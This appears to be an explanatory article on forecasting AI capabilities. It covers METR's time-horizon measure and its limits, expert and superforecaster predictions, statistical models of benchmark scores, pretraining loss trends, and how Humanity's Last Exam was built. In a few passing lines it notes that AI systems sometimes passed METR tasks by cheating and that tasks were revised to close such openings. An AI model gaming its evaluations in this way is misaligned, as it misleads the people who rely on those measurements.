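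1. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity to complete each task as quickly as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of their successful times, so times of one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. For some tasks METR has no reliable human times and uses an expert's estimate.
2. The AI system attempts each task six times. A program marks the attempts, and reviewers look for any that passed by cheating.
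3. METR fits a logistic curve to the system's chance of success against the logarithm of task length.
4. The 50% horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives a formula for the horizon, which is equivalent to this curve:

chance of success on a task of length t = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β),

where h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness. This is the curve from item response theory again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty.

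Suppose a model attempts ten tasks of each length six times, with these results:

| Task length | Successes in 60 attempts | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 48 | 4 to 1 |
| 1 hour | 40 | 2 to 1 |
| 2 hours | 30 | 1 to 1 |
| 4 hours | 20 | 1 to 2 |
| 8 hours | 12 | 1 to 4 |

The odds of success halve each time the task length doubles, so β is 1. The 50% horizon is two hours, and the 80% horizon, where the odds are 4 to 1, is 30 minutes. If β were 0.5 and the 50% horizon were still two hours, the 80% horizon would be 7.5 minutes.

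A model with a two-hour horizon can succeed consistently on some two-hour tasks and fail consistently on others. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The two hours refer to the time a person would need, and models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. That person is assumed to be new to the project, like a freelance contractor, and someone who already knew it would probably need less time.

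### Why a measure in hours still has a ceiling

Unlike a percentage score, a horizon can keep doubling as long as there are longer tasks. But METR estimates it from success rates on the tasks it has, and those rates become less informative near 100%, like any other benchmark score. Suppose the longest tasks in a suite are five that take 16 hours each, and β is 1. A model with a 40-hour horizon would solve about 3.6 of them on average, one with an 80-hour horizon 4.2, and one with a 160-hour horizon 4.5. The two doublings from 40 to 160 hours would take 14 months at the original rate but change the result by less than one task.

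METR's suite in early 2026 was much like this invented one. Tokenfeed's *The benchmarks have blinked first* reports that only five of the suite's 228 tasks took more than 16 hours. 4o4 AI's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*, a summary of METR's note, reports that none took more than 30 hours.

METR had just enlarged the suite. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) describes adding 73 tasks, removing 15 and revising 53, often because a description was confusing or a model could cheat. The number of tasks lasting eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31, but METR had timed people on only five of the 31 and estimated the length of the rest. It also changed the software that runs the tests, which made little difference.

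The longer tasks narrowed the intervals considerably. The table shows three successive estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. The last comes from METR's data file, as reproduced in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

| Estimate for Claude Opus 4.5 | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original suite | 4.8 hours | 1.8 to 21 hours |
| Version 1.1, January 2026 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
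| Data file, October 2026 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours |

Between the second and third estimates, METR corrected a mistake in how it fitted the curves. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% but affected earlier models less. METR cites this as an example of its results becoming more sensitive to the choice of analysis as the suite saturates.

### Cotra's forecast and its revision

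On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR forecast that the longest 50% horizon at the end of the year would be 24 hours. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th about 40. Claude Opus 4.5 then held the record, at about five hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), she explains that the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours, and that she raised this figure because growth might recently have sped up.

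The answer depended heavily on which years a forecaster used to measure the trend. Two weeks later, METR published doubling times for three periods. Claude Opus 4.5 came out about 400 days before the end of 2026, so starting from five hours they give:

| Trend measured since | Doubling time | Horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 21 hours |
| 2023 | 131 days | 42 hours |
| 2024 | 89 days | 113 hours |

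Cotra's median forecast was close to the first of these, and her 80th percentile was close to the second. By 5 March she had moved to the third.

Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5, changed her mind. METR estimated its horizon at about 12 hours, whereas the seven-month trend would have given a little over six. But the 95% interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and its lower end was barely above the estimate for Opus 4.5, so the measurement alone could not rule out very slow progress.

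Cotra did not take the 12 hours literally either. In her Planned Obsolescence essay, as reposted on the Effective Altruism Forum, she noted that the suite had 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least once and four reliably. AI agents had also written a web browser and a C compiler, projects that would take a person weeks or months, though the results were imperfect and the instructions very precise. She no longer found it very plausible that systems would still fail half of 24-hour tasks after ten more months. Her new guess for the end of the year was over 100 hours, if it could be measured at all.

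Her forecast for the whole year held up for only seven weeks. Her January reasoning was sensible, but she added only a few hours to account for the faster recent trend, which implied a result two to five times higher. A wider distribution would have allowed for both trends.

### Forecasting the doubling time

AI Digest and AI Futures Project repeated their survey for 2026 and closed it on 25 January. It included a question about the doubling time of METR's time horizon. Manifold has a prediction market on the same question, *What will be the METR time horizon doubling time in 2026?* At one point, its traders gave a 53% chance to a doubling time below four months and a 5% chance to one above seven.

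The rules require the best-fitting doubling time for leading models as of 31 December 2026. They also allow the use of a new METR suite, as long as its tasks are about as hard as tasks of the same length in the old one.

A doubling time is less sensitive than a horizon to errors in measuring how long tasks take people. If METR had overestimated the length of every task by a factor of two, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would not change. ErnestScribbler (2026) tested this in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* by reanalysing METR's data. METR normally treats each task's human time as exact and ignores people who failed. Counting the failures raised horizons by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error as large as the typical difference between people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time never changed by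 more than 10% in the reanalysis.

That result would not hold if the errors grew with task length. For example, METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger professionals, a possibility ErnestScribbler could not test.

The same increase in time horizon may also represent different amounts of AI progress, depending on the starting length. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) fitted a more flexible curve to 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. Difficulty for AI hardly rose as tasks lengthened from 2 to 30 minutes, then rose steadily. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models passed through the easier range between GPT-4, with a horizon under four minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with one of about an hour. A trend that includes those years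 may understate the difficulty of later progress.

Several forecasters nevertheless expected fast growth. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4, and Eli Lifland cut his from 5.5 to 4.5, both citing METR's new suite and the latest models. *METR Time Horizons*, an essay about version 1.1, put recent growth at about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It forecast a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a large share of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which models practise tasks and learn from their successes.

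A forecaster predicting the automation of programming must also decide how long a horizon it requires. Kokotajlo had thought three years of human work, at 80% reliability, but he lowered this to one year because of Opus 4.6. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports much less uncertainty about the speed-up that would correspond to full automation, so it adds a second method based on how much AI speeds up programmers.

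### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a three-year series of surveys in which AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public give probabilities. Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026, included two questions about METR's 80% horizon. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the medians.

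| Group | Longest 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year of 80% success on tasks of 8 hours or more |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. On 8 May, three days before it closed, METR published an 80% horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. That was above the public's median forecast and within half an hour of the other two medians, with more than seven months of the year left.

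The experts' two medians imply different rates of progress. Going from 1.5 hours in April to 3.4 in December means doubling about every seven months, which matches METR's original trend. Reaching eight hours during 2030 from 3.4 at the end of 2026 would mean doubling only every two and a half to three years. Some experts may have expected progress to stall. Others may have read "8 hours or more" as including tasks much longer than eight hours, which would make the second question harder than the first.

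Question wording matters even more for LEAP's forecasts of artificial general intelligence. The median expert in Wave 8 gave an 80% probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panelists will agree that such intelligence exists. This is easy to misreport as "80% of experts expect it". The institute revised its first LEAP report, *Introducing LEAP*, after the blogger titotal identified an error involving a question in which respondents had to predict the panel's later judgements.

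LEAP's most obvious underestimate was on the "hard" section of LiveCodeBench Pro, a set of competition programming problems that the benchmark's makers replace regularly. In Wave 4, in November and December 2025, the median expert forecast a record score of 14% for 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median forecast. However, a quarter of the superforecasters had expected at least 60% by 2030.

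The score was a smaller improvement than it appears, because the set had only 15 problems. One commenter noted that the top four earlier models had each solved one problem, but together had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, only two more. Luck could also have helped, although a model that solves 14% of such problems would solve five or more out of 15 only about 5% of the time. The forecast of 14% was clearly too low, but 15 problems are too few to show by how much.

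### Measurements near the top of the suite

METR had plenty of tasks around the length of Mythos Preview's 80% horizon, but not around its 50% horizon. Tokenfeed reports that METR estimated the 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. The table compares Mythos Preview with earlier models.

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Top of interval divided by bottom |
|---|---|---|---|
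| o3 | 2.0 hours | 1.2 to 3.4 hours | 2.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.9 hours | 2.7 to 10.4 hours | 3.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 12 |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early) | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours | 6.5 |

The o3 figures predate the March correction. The interval for Mythos Preview is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but this is little reason for more confidence because the suite has no tasks anywhere near 55 hours long.

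When METR added Mythos Preview to its page, it also warned that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". It continued to display point estimates, but its policy is to publish only estimates it can stand behind, and it added no more models for at least five months. Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 were among the models without a time horizon, so a forecaster following only METR's page would have seen no progress over the summer.

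*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new measurements on 20 November, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". METR had added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that models including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months.

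If a working week is 40 hours, GPT-6 Astra was at about the 80th percentile of Cotra's January forecast. Her March guess of over 100 hours looks too high, since the doubling time amounts to tenfold growth a year, and at that rate a 40-hour horizon would take almost five months to reach 100. That rate is in the middle of the Manifold traders' range and slightly faster than Kokotajlo and Lifland had estimated. It also means that the slowdown *METR Time Horizons* predicted had not started by November.

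These comparisons are rough because Faisal's article gives no interval for the working week and most of the human completion times for the new tasks are estimates. Measuring those times is expensive, since timing three engineers on one 40-hour task takes three weeks of paid work. If METR's estimates for the longest tasks are too high by half, the leading models' horizons could be too high by a similar proportion.

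Horizons on everyday work may be far shorter than METR's trend suggests. Faisal reports that the investor Ramez Naam calculated horizons from data OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published about their own work. At 80% reliability, Naam put the horizon at about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google. Extrapolating METR's trend gave about 11 hours and five hours, which are 41 and 33 times as long. Unlike much office work, METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, and a program can usually mark the answers. Both extrapolated horizons are well above what Wave 8's panelists expected by the end of 2026.

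As tasks get longer, it also becomes less clear what their length measures. Cotra argues that several people can't usefully share an hour of debugging, but can often build different parts of a month-long software project at the same time. If every long project could be divided this way, systems that could reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size, and horizons would suddenly rise. She doubts it will work that well, because dividing a six-month project cleanly enough might itself take two months. One of her colleagues has proposed measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. For most of METR's tasks so far, that is about the same as the time one person needs, but the two could differ greatly for projects lasting months.

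## Statistical models that predict benchmark scores

The forecasts described so far came mostly from human judgement. A statistical model replaces part of that judgement with a curve fitted to past scores. Such models are easier to check, because a researcher can hide some known scores, fit the curve to the rest and measure how far off the predictions are, without waiting years to learn the outcome.

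### From computing power or release date to a score

The simplest method assumes that scores follow the logistic curve as some input x increases:

score = σ(a·x + b).

The input is usually the model's release date or the logarithm of the number of arithmetic operations used to train it, and the researcher chooses the parameters a and b to fit past scores. In 2024 David Owen related computing power to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks. According to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025), he could predict average performance over many tasks but not on a single task.

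Computing power is hard to use as an input because training methods keep improving. Ho and colleagues note that GPT-5 performed about as well as xAI's Grok 4, released a month earlier, with about a fifth of the training computation. They estimate that the computation needed to reach a given ability falls roughly sixfold a year, with a range from no fall to fiftyfold. Most leading companies have also stopped publishing how much computation they use for training. Release dates, by contrast, are public, and a trend over time includes both better methods and bigger training runs.

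Pimpale and colleagues tested both inputs, alone and with an intermediate step. In the two-step version, a straight line first predicts a measure of general ability from the date or computing power, and a logistic curve then predicts the benchmark score from that measure. They tried two measures:

- Elo is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see two models' answers and vote for the better one. As in chess, a model gains points by beating highly rated opponents.
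- PC-1 is a weighted average of benchmark scores, with weights chosen to capture as much as possible of the variation between models.

Suppose the best Elo rating rises by 100 points a year, and each 100 points raises the log-odds of the score on some benchmark by 1. If the best model scores 30% today, the two-step method predicts a score of 54% in a year.

To test the six combinations, the team split 38 models into four groups by release date. They fitted each method to the first group to predict the second, then to the first two to predict the third, and so on. The table shows the root-mean-square error for record-setting models on six benchmarks. This measure counts large misses more heavily than a plain average does.

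| Input | Directly to score | Through Elo | Through PC-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power | 11.9 points | 19.7 points | 10.5 points |
| Release date | 12.5 points | 9.5 points | 8.2 points |

The method that used the release date with an intermediate step did best. But few models set records, so the differences between methods are noisy. Some of the test periods also lasted only two months. An error of 8 or 9 points over a few months is not especially small, and we can infer little from the test about the error over a year.

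The team then made real forecasts for January 2026, one for models in a plain scaffold and one for models in the best published scaffold. They used release dates and Elo because nearly every leading model had a rating. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the team's own scaffold and 62.2% in the best public one. The paper appeared in February 2025, a month after the AI Digest survey closed, so its forecasts can be compared with the survey's medians.

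| Benchmark | Plain scaffold | Best scaffold | Survey median | Record at end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 62% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | No forecast | 1.1 | 1.13 |

On the first two benchmarks, the fitted curves and the survey respondents erred in the same direction and by similar amounts. On RE-Bench the respondents did far better, even allowing for the two problems missing from the final result. Pimpale and colleagues had warned that their RE-Bench forecast might be too low, because METR had put little effort into getting the best performance from the models whose scores the forecast used. They had also fitted their curves almost entirely to models from before reasoning models became common. The survey respondents could read about o3 and adjust their forecasts, but the curve only extended the older trend.

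The team's intervals were wide enough to allow for some of this. They expected a RE-Bench score of 1 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. The record passed 1 at least a year before the central date, but within the 95% interval. For SWE-bench Verified, they expected 90% around March 2026, and Anthropic had reported 93.9% by June.

### All-or-nothing scores

Owen's difficulty predicting scores on single tasks is partly mathematical. Many benchmarks give credit only for a completely correct answer, so steady improvement on a task with many steps can show up as a sudden rise in the score.

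Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right, and its chance of getting each step right rises by 10 percentage points a year. If the steps are independent, its chance of finishing the task is its chance of getting one step right, raised to the tenth power.

| Year | Chance of getting one step right | Chance of getting all ten right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 70% | 2.8% |
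| 4 | 80% | 10.7% |
| 5 | 90% | 34.9% |

A forecaster who saw only the last column in year 3 would see a gain of 2.2 points and might predict about 7% for year 5, but the actual score would be almost five times as high. A forecaster who saw the middle column could extend a straight line and predict year 5 exactly. Fitting a logistic curve would give the first forecaster only limited help, because scores of 0.1% and 0.6% are hard to tell apart on a benchmark of a few hundred tasks.

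Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo responded in 2023 to the sudden jumps that other researchers had found in BIG-Bench. They argued, in Pimpale and colleagues' summary, that whether an ability seems to appear suddenly depends heavily on how answers are scored, and that progress that looks sudden on one measure can look smooth on another. Smoother measures, such as partial credit for finished steps and the probability a model gives to the correct answer, can reveal progress while the official score is still near zero, when forecasters most need that information.

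Forecasters still have to convert the success rate per step back into the official score, and the conversion magnifies errors. If the chance of completing each step is between 93% and 97%, the chance of finishing ten steps is between 48% and 74%, and the chance of finishing fifty is between 3% and 22%. The steps may also differ in difficulty. If a model always fails the last of ten steps, it can improve on the other nine for years, raising its average partial credit, without ever finishing a task.

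### Capability indexes

A single benchmark also gives a short history, because models start near zero and reach the ceiling within a few years. Ho and colleagues combined 38 benchmarks into one longer history. Their equation gives each model m an ability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α:

score of m on b = σ(α_b·(C_m − D_b)).

The statistical model was fitted to 1,324 scores from 179 models. These cover only about a fifth of the possible pairs of model and benchmark, since nobody runs every model on every test, but the gaps do not prevent a comparison.

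| Model | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| P | 50% | Not tested |
| Q | 73% | 5% |
| R | 88% | 27% |
| S | Not tested | 73% |

1. The scale needs a fixed starting point, so give the old test a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The log-odds of the scores on it are then the abilities: 0 for P, 1 for Q and 2 for R.
2. Q and R took both tests. On the new one their log-odds are about −3 and −1, so one extra unit of ability adds 2 log-odds. The new test's slope is therefore 2, and its difficulty is 2.5.
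3. S scored 73% on the new test, which is 1 log-odds. Solving 2 × (C − 2.5) = 1 gives S an ability of 3.

S is 3 units ahead of P, even though the two models have no test in common. Linking two tests this way requires at least two models of different ability with scores on both, because the new test has two unknowns, its slope and its difficulty. Real scores never fit exactly, so Ho and colleagues used a computer to search for the values that minimize the squared errors plus a penalty on extreme values. They used WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, as the fixed point and dropped any model with three or fewer scores.

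Because scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about ability, a model's place on the scale depends mainly on benchmarks that are neither too easy nor too hard for it. For the same reason, the difficulty of a new benchmark stays uncertain until some model does well on it. The equation also assumes that scores can range from 0% to 100%, so a benchmark's faulty questions count as difficult ones.

### Forecasts from an index

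On this scale GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60, GPT-4o 1.77, o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. The record ability rose by 0.55 units a year, with a 95% interval of 0.45 to 0.67. To forecast a benchmark score, one extends this trend and uses the benchmark's curve to convert the predicted ability into a score. In the invented example, a year's rise of 0.55 from R's ability of 2 would raise the record score on the new test from 27% to about 52%. The interval for the annual rise gives a range of only 48% to 58%, but this excludes changes in the trend and errors in the benchmark's curve.

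Ho and colleagues extended the trend line to October 2028 and obtained an ability of about 4.4. That would put the gap above GPT-5 at roughly three times the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. They also found a formula that converts ability, C, into METR's time horizon, exp(3.69·C − 4.58) minutes. For o3 it gives 108 minutes (1.8 hours), within METR's 95% interval of 1.2 to 3.4 hours.

Later evidence is encouraging. Extending the line from GPT-5's release in August 2025 to November 2026 gives an ability of 3.34 and a time horizon of about 38 hours. At that point, GPT-6 Astra was reportedly finishing tasks about a working week long. On Epoch AI's rescaled version of the index, the record rose from 144.63 for Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 to 150.00 for GPT-5 that August. The same pace would have given 158.7 by early March 2026, and GPT-5.4 Pro reached 158.55. This agreement looks a little better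 than it should, because Epoch AI re-estimates old models as new scores arrive, so nobody could have made exactly that forecast in August 2025.

The team's own tests were less encouraging, though one used a difficult cutoff, September 2024, just before reasoning models arrived. Using only data up to then, they would have slightly underestimated progress over the next year, and including sparse data from before 2023 made the underestimate larger. In a separate check with tenfold cross-validation, which hides a tenth of the data at a time and predicts it from the rest, they reported a mean squared error equivalent to about 10 percentage points. This mostly fills gaps in the records of models that already have other scores, which is easier than predicting scores for a model that does not exist yet.

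A single number also doesn't show what a model specialises in. Claude models scored higher than the equation predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which tests identifying where a photograph was taken. Gemini models scored higher than predicted on GeoBench. A record on one benchmark may therefore depend on which company leads as well as the general level of the field.

The same issue makes a change of pace harder to detect. Ho and colleagues fitted two straight lines to the record and found that the slope nearly doubled in spring 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. But their procedure also found an acceleration in 38% of simulated histories that contained none. Epoch AI later found an acceleration around the arrival of reasoning models, though not on WeirdML V2, where models have only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. The blogger nostalgebraist argues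 in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024, that only OpenAI's models sped up at that point. By this account, Anthropic's models sped up by a similar factor only in late 2025, and then took over the record. If so, the industry's trend combines the trends of successive leading companies, and one company's slope can be a poor predictor of progress after another takes the lead.

### A trend that broke

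Pretraining loss, also called log-perplexity, gives companies a smoother measure of progress than any benchmark score. Language models first learn to predict the next token in a large body of text, a stage called pretraining, and the loss is their average error at this task. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". One gives the model the first three words, looks up the probability it assigned to "chocolate", and takes the negative natural logarithm of that probability. The loss is the average of these numbers over all the tokens in a text. If the model gave every correct token a 50% chance, its loss would be 0.69.

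In November 2026, *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reported the losses of OpenAI's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of the company's own code that the models had not seen in training. METR analysed 13 of these models. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) reported that the loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year, or 7.1 times as fast, after a break in February 2026. Equivalently, the typical probability that OpenAI's best model gave to the correct token grew by about 2% a year before the break and about 17% a year after it.

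A forecaster in February 2026 would have had more than three years of smooth data and no obvious reason to expect a break. Extending the line to November would have given a further fall of 0.017, compared with 0.117 at the new rate. A conventional interval around the old line would not have helped much, because it is calculated from the scatter of points around the trend, on the assumption that the trend continues.

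Deciding which slope to use now is no easier. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. If so, the steep section partly reflects catching up, and the average over the four years from late 2022 might be the better guide. Over that period, the loss fell by roughly 0.05 a year, about a third of the recent rate. But if AI systems are now speeding up research, even the recent rate could be too slow.

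Some of the change might also be a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects one and that OpenAI acknowledges having little test text. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve. A change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens can't easily account for a break in 2026 either, because that change, which altered what the loss averages over, came with GPT-4o in 2024.

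Loss would have misled benchmark forecasters even before the break. Mowshowitz observes that loss barely differed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, while benchmark records rose enormously. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which takes place after pretraining. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that loss can forecast how strong a model will be at the end of pretraining but does not depend on that later stage. The two measures therefore broke from their trends almost two years apart, and neither break would have been visible in the other measure.

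### Language models that guess scores

Language models' training text includes a great deal about AI systems, so researchers have also tried asking a model to predict a system's score. Shan, Yang and Zhao (2026), in *How Much Do Language Models Already Know About AI Systems*, gave Claude Opus 5.5 a system's name, a few public facts about it and a few sample questions from a benchmark, and asked what fraction of the benchmark the system would answer correctly. They used this method in an entry for a competition in which forecasters predict a system's answers to unseen questions.

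Their method moves Claude's guess a quarter of the way towards 50%, then counts the adjusted guess as four graded answers. If Claude guesses 90%, the starting prediction is 80%. If the system then gets two of its first four real answers right, the prediction becomes (2 + 4 × 0.8)/8, or 65%. In trial runs of the competition, the starting predictions had an average squared error of 0.199 before the first answer, compared with 0.250 for always guessing 50%.

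On seven public benchmarks, Claude's guesses explained between 50% and 89% of the true differences between systems. That sounds more impressive than it is, because the calculation removes the average error first:

share explained = 1 − (variance of the errors / variance of the true scores),

with a correction for the limited number of questions. If five systems really score 20%, 30%, 40%, 50% and 60%, and Claude guesses 30 points too high for each, the share is 100%. The measure rewards getting the order and spacing right, and a forecast of a record needs the level as well. On a larger set of 400 cases, where the level did count, the guesses were about as accurate as an estimate from eight of the system's own answers. Anyone who can run the system could therefore match Claude with eight questions.

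All seven benchmarks and all the systems on them were older than Claude's training cutoff, the date its training text ends. On eight benchmarks released after the cutoff, Claude's guesses still explained 49% of the variation between systems, but release dates alone explained 35%. For a given pair of systems, Claude picked the better one only 2 percentage points more often than a rule that always picks the newer one (90% interval −1 to +6). GPT-4.1, an older model, shows the same decline. It beat the release-date rule by 21 points for systems from before its own cutoff but did 4 points worse than the rule for later ones.

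Claude's orderings seem to depend mainly on prior knowledge of each system. Given only a system's name and sample questions, Claude ordered 81.7% of pairs correctly, compared with 82.0% when given the full description. This knowledge is least useful for forecasting records, because next year's record-holder usually has no name yet. For systems released after the cutoff, published scores on other benchmarks gave the best ordering, with 83% of pairs correct. This supports using something like a capability index once a new system has scores on a few benchmarks.

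The training cutoff mattered less for a different problem, guessing how hard a new test will be. In *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, Park, Mendes and colleagues (2025) collected 2,290 published scores of GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For each score, they described the task and the testing method, without the benchmark's name or any results, and asked other language models to predict the score. GPT-5's average error was 14.7 points on scores from 2023 and 2024 and 14.8 on scores from 2025, which came after its cutoff. Always predicting the average of the actual scores would have given average errors of 21.4 and 23.0 points, though a real forecaster would not have known that average.

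GPT-5 probably stayed accurate because only the tests were new to it, and many papers had discussed the two systems being tested. People also found the task hard. GPT-5 did better than seven doctoral students, who made 140 of the same predictions and missed by 19.6 points on average. The constant guess missed by 21.7 points on those cases.

Park and colleagues suggest using such predictions to decide which benchmarks to build. GPT-5 was better at judging which of two parts of a benchmark would be harder than at predicting the score on either, especially when the true scores were far apart. A designer could use it to discard a proposed test that current models would probably pass easily, before paying experts to write the questions. But with errors of 15 points, it could not reliably distinguish a test on which models would initially score 5% from one on which they would score 20%.

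## How hard benchmarks are built and how long they last

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) tested every proposed question on several leading models and rejected those the models could answer, so nobody had to predict which questions would be hard for models. This made the exam very hard, but it also makes the first scores easy to misread.

### The making of Humanity's Last Exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) introduced HLE, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and Scale AI, a data company. The first version had 3,000 questions, and its makers meant HLE to be "the final closed-ended academic benchmark of its kind". In a closed-ended test, every question has a fixed answer that a grader can check. About 41% of the questions are mathematics. Another question asks how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports.

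The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium describe how they chose their benchmark's questions in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026).

1. The organisers offered $500,000 in prizes: $5,000 for each of the best 50 questions and $500 for each of the next 500. Anyone whose question they accepted could also become a co-author. Nearly 1,000 people contributed.
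2. Contributors wrote original questions with short answers and full solutions. The answers had to be hard to find online.
3. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 attempted each question, and two more OpenAI models attempted those without images. A question with a written answer went forward only if every model failed. A multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, since that might be a lucky guess. Out of more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, about 13,000 passed.
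4. Reviewers with graduate degrees graded these questions and suggested improvements, which left about 6,000 candidates. Organisers and expert reviewers then approved the final set and kept some questions private, to check later whether models had merely learned the public ones.
5. After the release, the organisers rewarded people for reporting errors. They also looked for questions that models could answer only with a search engine, and removed those whose answers were easy to find.

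Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam* dates the final set of 2,500 public questions to 3 April 2025.

Contributors could change a question and try again, so the 70,000 attempts represent fewer than 70,000 different questions. If a model reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, for instance, the organisers encouraged the contributor to add more answer options.

### Why the first scores were so low

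The best early score on the full set was 8.0%, from o1, and GPT-4o scored 2.7%. "Humanity's Last Exam" acknowledges that the scores are low partly because of the filter. These models had already failed nearly all of the questions once, and they scored above zero mainly because their answers vary between attempts.

Suppose a model attempts 1,000 proposed questions. It always solves 400 of them, solves another 200 half the time and never solves the remaining 400, so it scores about 50%. The filter then removes the questions it solved, which are the first 400 and about 100 of the 200. When the model takes the finished test, it solves about 50 of the 500 questions left, or 10%, even though its ability hasn't changed.

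Suppose a second model always solves 50 questions that the first model never solves, never solves 50 that the first always solves, and is otherwise the same. It would also score 50% on the original 1,000 questions, but about 20% on the finished test. A forecaster who plotted both models' scores on the finished test would see the record double, even though the second model is no better overall.

HLE shows little sign of this second problem. DeepSeek's R1 was not one of the filter models, yet it scored only 8.5% on the questions without images. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, which came out after the test, scored 7.8%. Filtering against several models probably helped, because a seventh model will usually get a question wrong if six others did.

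The filter pushed the scores of GPT-4o and o1 towards zero, so a trend line through them is a poor guide to the pace of progress. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI warn that small changes near zero are not strong evidence of improvement. It is safer to start the trend with models released after the filter was applied.

Even then, the low starting point mostly reflects the date of the test. If someone used the same method in late 2026, the models available then would also start near the bottom, although they are far more capable than o1. A forecaster therefore can't infer from a first score of 8% how many years of progress lie ahead.

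### Wrong answers that pass the filter

A question with a wrong answer key is very likely to pass such a filter, because a model that answers it correctly appears to fail. Suppose 5% of HLE's 70,000 attempts had wrong keys. Nearly all of these 3,500 would pass, making up more than a quarter of the 13,000 questions that passed. Human reviewers would then have to catch them, but HLE's organisers did not expect reviewers to verify every solution in full.

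The organisers later had students from leading American universities solve two samples of 200 questions. After removing or revising questions with faults found in the first sample, they estimated that experts would disagree with 15.4% of the public set. Such estimates depend on what counts as disagreement. In one review of biology, chemistry and health questions, the disagreement rate was 18% when several experts discussed each question, but 25% when a single objection was enough. FutureHouse, a research organisation, had earlier estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were wrong.

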